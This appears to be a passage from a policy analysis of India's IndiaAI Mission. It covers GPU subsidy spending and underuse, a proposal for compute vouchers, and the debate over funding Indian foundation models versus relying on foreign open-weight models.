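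IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore in the nearly two years since the Mission began, or 3.9% of its five-year budget. The budget for 2026–27 is ₹1,000 crore. Even if the Mission spent all of that and the full ₹800 crore from the year before, its total spending by March 2027 would be only about ₹1,820 crore, less than a fifth of what the Cabinet approved.

Takshashila describes more than ₹1,100 crore of compute subsidies as "disbursed", most of it for companies building AI models. IndiaAI had received less than half that amount for all seven pillars, so most of the subsidies must have been approved but not yet paid.

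Reddy warned in 2024 that the state would spend too much public money on computing. So far it has struggled to spend what it set aside. The finance ministry cut MeitY's allocation for 2026–27 by about 17%, partly because of low spending on the Mission (Das, 2026, *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending*). ThePrint reported that a parliamentary committee was concerned about MeitY's failure to secure enough money and criticised delays in releasing funds. Late subsidies could also hold back use of the GPUs.

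### How the government and suppliers respond

The government defends the scheme mainly on price. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, says the average price of ₹65 an hour is about a third of the global cost, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). Subbarao agrees that the low price has given researchers an alternative to cloud services priced in dollars. The government also argues that the scheme opens up hardware that a few corporations control in many other countries.

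New users are still joining, though many are in government. Of the first 190 approved projects, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to startups and small businesses, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

Low use has not changed the government's plans to expand. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told industry leaders that more capacity was "the need of the hour", as Times of Oman reported in *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). Expanding may be reasonable even when most GPUs are idle, because training a large model takes thousands of powerful chips at once, and idle L4s cannot replace them. Subbarao said much of the scheme's hardware suited inference better than training the most advanced models. The government would need to publish usage for each type of GPU to show that a shortage of chips suited to training is the problem.

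In September 2025, suppliers and some AI companies asked for the Mission's budget to be doubled, according to Das and Aryan (2025), *Push for more AI funds*, but an official said the ministry had received no such proposal and wasn't considering one. The permission to sell GPU time abroad also came at the suppliers' request, to keep them profitable until Indian demand picks up.

Panicker and Reddy's warning about low prices looks more credible after this request, especially since officials accept that the foreign rates will have to be higher. But idle hardware would be a problem at almost any price. If customers pay the average L1 price of ₹115 an hour and use 22% of the GPUs, suppliers earn about ₹26 an hour for each GPU they have committed.

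The government's plan to buy five years of GPU time resembles a recommendation by the Centre for Society and Policy that the state act as a long-term customer and attract private investment instead of subsidising prices indefinitely. The plan would make suppliers' income more secure, but it wouldn't create new users.

### Would vouchers work better?

In the same February 2026 post, the Takshashila Institution proposed vouchers that users could spend with any provider meeting common technical standards. A researcher could spend a voucher with Amazon, Microsoft or an Indian company and start work through an ordinary cloud website. In return, users would have to release their models and datasets openly, which the current scheme doesn't require. The voucher proposal can't be credited to Reddy personally, but it fits his preference for markets.

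Vouchers would give users a wider choice of hardware and services, and officials would no longer have to match users with suppliers. Someone would still have to decide who gets a voucher and how much it's worth. The process would be faster only if the government accepted lighter checks and the risk of funding some weak projects.

Vouchers could also cost the Mission much more. At the scheme's first-round prices, an hour on one H100 SXM costs the user ₹102 and the Mission ₹68. At the market price of ₹480, a voucher would have to cover ₹378 to keep the user's share at ₹102, more than five times the present subsidy. A large buyer could negotiate a better rate, but even at ₹250 an hour the subsidy would more than double.

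The requirement to release models openly would suit university researchers better than startups that need to keep their work private. Vouchers might also send more public money to American cloud companies and less to the Indian providers that Panicker and Reddy thought the scheme could help.

A small trial would still be worthwhile because it would help separate the causes of underuse. The Mission could offer vouchers for requests under 5,000 GPU-hours at the same subsidised prices, without requiring approval from the monthly committee. A large rise in use would suggest that the approval process had been holding people back, while little change would suggest weak demand or a price that is still too high.

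## Should public money go to Indian foundation models or to something else?

Reddy wants the government to spend less on computing, but he still sees many other uses for public money. He set out his alternative in March 2026, in the Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*. He argues that India probably can't build every part of an AI system itself, so it should rely on open-source models, concentrate on useful applications and get AI into wide use. He wants sovereignty to give India the freedom to choose technology in its own interest, even if much of it comes from abroad.

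### Can India afford a frontier model?

Reddy thinks India should not try to build frontier models, the most capable of the day, mainly because of the cost. The Mission's budget is about $1.2 billion over five years, or about $240 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 380 times that annual amount. Reddy expects a few companies to dominate the frontier. He would settle for competition among firms from several countries, even if none is Indian.

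Reddy had already raised doubts about talent in *Building the Yard*. India has 16% of the world's AI workforce, but over 80% of its best AI researchers move abroad. He concluded that Indian companies would struggle to build world-class models but could compete well in applications.

The ratio of 380 overstates the gap, because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine, YouTube and a cloud business. The cost of a single model is a fairer comparison. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, subject to its licence.) They also quote Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, who says Chinese firms spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies and stay six to nine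 months behind them.

So the Mission's average annual budget would just about pay for one such model. It would not also cover the experiments that come first, serving users, or a replacement when the model falls behind a few months later. India could probably afford to get near the frontier once, but staying there would take far more money than the Mission has.

### The farming example

Reddy would rather spend the money on agriculture, healthcare and education. Huge numbers of people need help in these areas but can't pay much for it, so he doesn't expect the frontier companies to build for them. This is a market failure, and he could not find one in computing.

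His example is an app that lets a farmer photograph a damaged plant and ask about it aloud in her own language. A small language model interprets the question and passes it to a specialised model trained on pictures of local pests and crop diseases. The specialised model identifies the pest, and the language model produces a spoken explanation of the remedy. Other specialised models could use local soil and weather data to suggest what to plant.

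Most of the farming knowledge in this system comes from the specialised models, which is why Reddy calls data the bottleneck. Cheap GPUs are of little use to a team without the data it needs, such as labelled pictures of the pests in its district. In many cases the datasets don't exist, and building them takes researchers, agricultural experts and farmers working together.

Reddy also considers large language models impractical for such apps at scale. They may soon become practical. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a Nikkei Asia report in which an investor says Indian startups are cutting costs by "an order of magnitude" with Chinese models. But even a very cheap large model would need local data, at least so that someone could check its advice before a farmer sprayed a field.

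The small language model in the example is itself a foundation model, and an Indian team may well have to build it. So Reddy objects to making Indian models the main thing the Mission funds, not to the models themselves.

### What has the Mission paid for?

The spending analysis that Sahdev credits to Reddy also appeared in *#146 Budget Analysis*, a newsletter Reddy wrote with Sridhar Krishna. They found that over 85% of the roughly ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies, or about ₹935 crore, had gone towards Indian generative AI models. That leaves some ₹165 crore for every other researcher, startup and government body in the scheme.

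By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* lists 12 for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight for small language models.

The largest award, ₹989 crore, went to BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). That is ten times Sarvam's reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore. Arssh Kumar, a computer science student writing in Rising Kashmir, calls Sarvam's 4,096 H100s the Mission's largest single allocation, which may be true of GPUs but not of money.

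The selected teams have released a fair number of models:

- Sarvam has language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and released the weights of the larger one in March 2026.
- Gnani.AI has a speech-to-speech model.
- BharatGen has several multilingual models.
- Avataar AI has a video generator.

IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reported that the Mission released two more models in November 2026. Chariot-1, a language model and a text-to-speech model that a startup trained from scratch in India, followed later that month, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

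Chariot-1 is fairly close to what Reddy's farming app would need. It covers English and ten Indian languages, and its language model comes in three sizes, the smallest with 745 million parameters, so that it can run on phones, laptops and in data centres (Faisal, 2026, *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*). The largest version has 10.7 billion parameters but uses only about four billion of them for each word or part of a word, which makes it cheaper to run.

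It is much harder to say how good these models are or how many people use them. The government's August reply to Parliament names the models but gives no test scores or user numbers. It says public institutions are using 20 AI tools from the Mission's hackathons and challenges, but these are separate from the foundation models. The releases show that Indian teams can train models, which has some value, but not that developers who were free to use any model would choose one of these.

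The evidence of demand is better for Indian-language services in general. Sahdev reports that Bhashini, the government's translation platform, handled around 2.5 billion requests in 2026. He treats each request as a person submitting a sentence, which is too generous because software can send thousands of requests on its own. Even so, the figure is some evidence that a free public language service can reach a large audience.

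### What would Reddy fund instead?

In December 2024, Reddy and Panicker proposed in *Strengthening the IndiaAI mission* that the government support open-source AI and let the market help choose the projects. The Deccan Herald, which published the article, summarises the idea as a grant fund with "10x support on private funding raised", so a team that raised ₹1 crore privately would get ₹10 crore from the fund. Reddy and Panicker preferred this to paying for a single innovation centre or picking particular startups. They also wanted the government to fund research on the risks of AI in India.

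Matching grants would test whether anyone outside government believes in a project, which the present selection process doesn't do. But a tenfold match is a weak test, because private backers would put up only about 9% of the money and could still make a large profit if the company did well. To get a grant as big as BharatGen's, a team would need about ₹99 crore of private money. Some investors would back poor projects on those terms, and a few founders might arrange sham investments to collect the grant. A smaller multiple would make investors more careful, but it would also help fewer open-source projects, which are hard to profit from because anyone can copy the result.

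Matching grants would also leave out some of the work Reddy cares about most. A team recording a language with few speakers is unlikely to find an investor, so the government would have to pay for the recording directly.

In *Building the Yard*, Reddy argued for spending public money on open datasets that represent India's whole population. Models make more mistakes about groups that are scarce in their training data, including women, minorities and the elderly. Private firms will produce too little of this data because most of the people who benefit from it never pay for it.

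Sahdev adds that collecting data is more urgent than subsidising GPUs. Computing power gets cheaper over time without India's help, while the internet is filling with machine-written text and some languages are losing their last fluent speakers. Even if GPU prices stop falling, researchers will still be able to rent GPUs in 2030, but they may not be able to find fluent speakers of those languages. Sahdev would still subsidise GPUs but spend any additional money on recording speech and on digitising court records, university theses and radio archives.

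Data projects can also waste money, for example on poor recordings that nobody uses, and the number of datasets on AIKosh is a weak measure of their quality. It would make sense to pay first for data that a particular project needs, such as the pest pictures for a farming app.

Reddy's principle for both models and government software is "public money, public code". If taxpayers fund a model, any Indian developer should be able to build on it. The Mission doesn't follow this consistently, because applicants keep the intellectual property in their models. Sarvam has still released weights, and BharatGen's grant is for open-source models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. The government could adopt Reddy's rule by letting applicants keep ownership but requiring them to publish under an open licence.

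Reddy notes that good open models from universities often fail because developers can't easily find or install them, and he wants public effort to go into distribution. He also wants the government to encourage useful applications by buying them. That would help with the lack of demand that has left many of the scheme's GPUs idle, since a hospital or farm department with a real problem and a budget would be a customer. But companies could end up building only what officials will buy.

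### The case for national models

S. Krishnan of the IT ministry says India should build its own models to represent its languages and culture, and to avoid depending too heavily on models from one country. He told Choudhury and Tripathi, in *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, that there was a good deal of debate early on about whether India should build models or simply use open-source ones and focus on applications. The second option is roughly Reddy's position. Because of this debate, the Mission began funding models later than its other work. The view that India needed both eventually won.

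The point about languages is a good reason to spend public money, but not necessarily on new models. With an open dataset of spoken Bhojpuri, for example, an Indian team could adapt a foreign open-weight model, and foreign companies could improve their own. Training from scratch gives a team more control, such as over how the model splits Indian scripts into pieces, which affects its speed and cost. To find out whether that control is worth the extra money, the Mission could compare its models with adapted foreign ones on the same Indian-language tasks, which would be fairly cheap.

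Krishnan accepts that an Indian model has to compete globally on performance, usability and price. That is a tough standard, and the government should publish the evidence needed to judge models by it.

Training models also gives researchers a reason to stay in India, and Reddy's own figures on emigration support this argument. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast called the choice between frontier research and wider use the wrong debate because India needs both. Without people who have trained a large model, a country may also struggle to judge or modify a foreign one. This seems a better reason to keep a few strong teams at work than to fund 20 proposals.

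In *Build, Not Buy*, an essay for Carnegie India, Bhandari (2026) criticises the focus on applications for a different reason. Bhandari wants India to ask what the world needs, rather than what India can build on someone else's infrastructure. Bhandari's model is the government's semiconductor mission, which has attracted chip factories and packaging plants. Most official papers on AI, by contrast, treat compute only as something to buy.

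Bhandari's argument is a fair challenge to Reddy. An Indian app that runs on foreign chips and a foreign model could lose access to either, and other countries would barely notice if the app disappeared. But the argument is mostly about hardware. A language model that competes with free ones would give India little leverage abroad, so the essay supports industrial policy for chips more than it supports the Mission's spending on models.

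### Can India rely on foreign models?

The March essay treats an American frontier model, an open-source model and an Indian one as equally acceptable, depending on the job. American frontier models proved less dependable than they had looked three months later, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were withdrawn on 12 June 2026 and did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A company that had built its product on them lost access for 19 days.

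Krishnan's worry about sudden cut-offs was therefore justified. But an Indian model is only one possible backup, and probably not the strongest. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That lag hardly matters for most of the uses Reddy has in mind.

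An open-weight model also creates less dependence than a closed one. When a ministry uses Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. If the ministry runs a downloaded model on hardware in India, nobody abroad sees the queries or can switch the model off. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), a reposted Hindustan Times opinion piece, concludes that the cheaper Chinese option might be the more sovereign one. But local hosting doesn't remove any political bias or hidden flaws from the model, so a ministry would still need to test it.

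The bigger risk is that the supply of new models stops. Reddy takes this seriously. In September 2026 he and Pranay Kotasthane published an article in The Hindu called *China's open AI advantage may not last forever*, and the August paper with Nitin Pai sets out the reasoning in detail. Kotasthane and colleagues think China has several independent reasons to keep giving models away: it costs less than it appears to, wins prestige, undercuts American companies' prices and brings customers to Chinese cloud services. They expect restrictions only after three changes, in roughly this order:

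1. China's hundreds of AI labs shrink to between five and eight large firms, few enough for Beijing to coordinate. This is under way.
2. Foreign developers come to depend on Chinese cloud services so heavily that leaving would be expensive. This is at an early stage.
3. Further Chinese releases add little to the pressure on American prices, because open models from other countries are already providing it. This has not happened yet.

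The paper's best guess is that restrictions will begin around late 2028 and come in gradually. Chinese labs might sell access to a new model for six months before releasing its weights, or require a commercial licence to use the largest models abroad.

China moved sooner than that, proposing new export controls on AI technology in October 2026. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), read the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of models, though it wasn't doing so yet. Reddy seems to take a similar view, judging by the title of his Indian Express article, *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, which is listed on the Takshashila Institution's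 *Artificial Intelligence* page. The 2028 forecast may still prove right about when actual restrictions start, but China is already preparing the legal basis for them.

If China cut off access to its open models, the harm to India would depend on how quickly other countries' open models could replace them. Kotasthane and colleagues think China would gain real leverage if that took 12 to 18 months, but little if it took only a few. Raschka's figures suggest the shorter period. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind Kimi. That lag could grow after a cut-off if American developers have been learning from Chinese releases, as Kotasthane and colleagues think labs everywhere do.

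India would be in more trouble if the US and China both restricted new open models. Those already on Indian computers would keep working but would slowly go out of date. Insurance against this is the best argument for funding some Indian model-building. India would need teams that can train and adapt good models when necessary, which should cost much less than trying to match the most advanced models every year. Reddy and his co-authors make a similar recommendation, that India keep access to several countries' models and build strength in applications, data, small-device computing and adapting models to particular fields.

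In November 2026, Sarvam's co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). That same month, the company drew criticism for planning to host open-weight models, including several from China, for customers. Critics asked whether a company with subsidised GPUs should build a business on foreign models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan called the question legitimate but thought the bigger problem was a policy that backs selected companies without building the industry around them.

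If Sarvam serves Chinese models on GPUs that taxpayers funded to train an Indian model, the government should ask for its money back. If Sarvam pays for the hardware itself, it is offering what Reddy's approach needs, which is foreign models that Indian customers can use without sending their data abroad.
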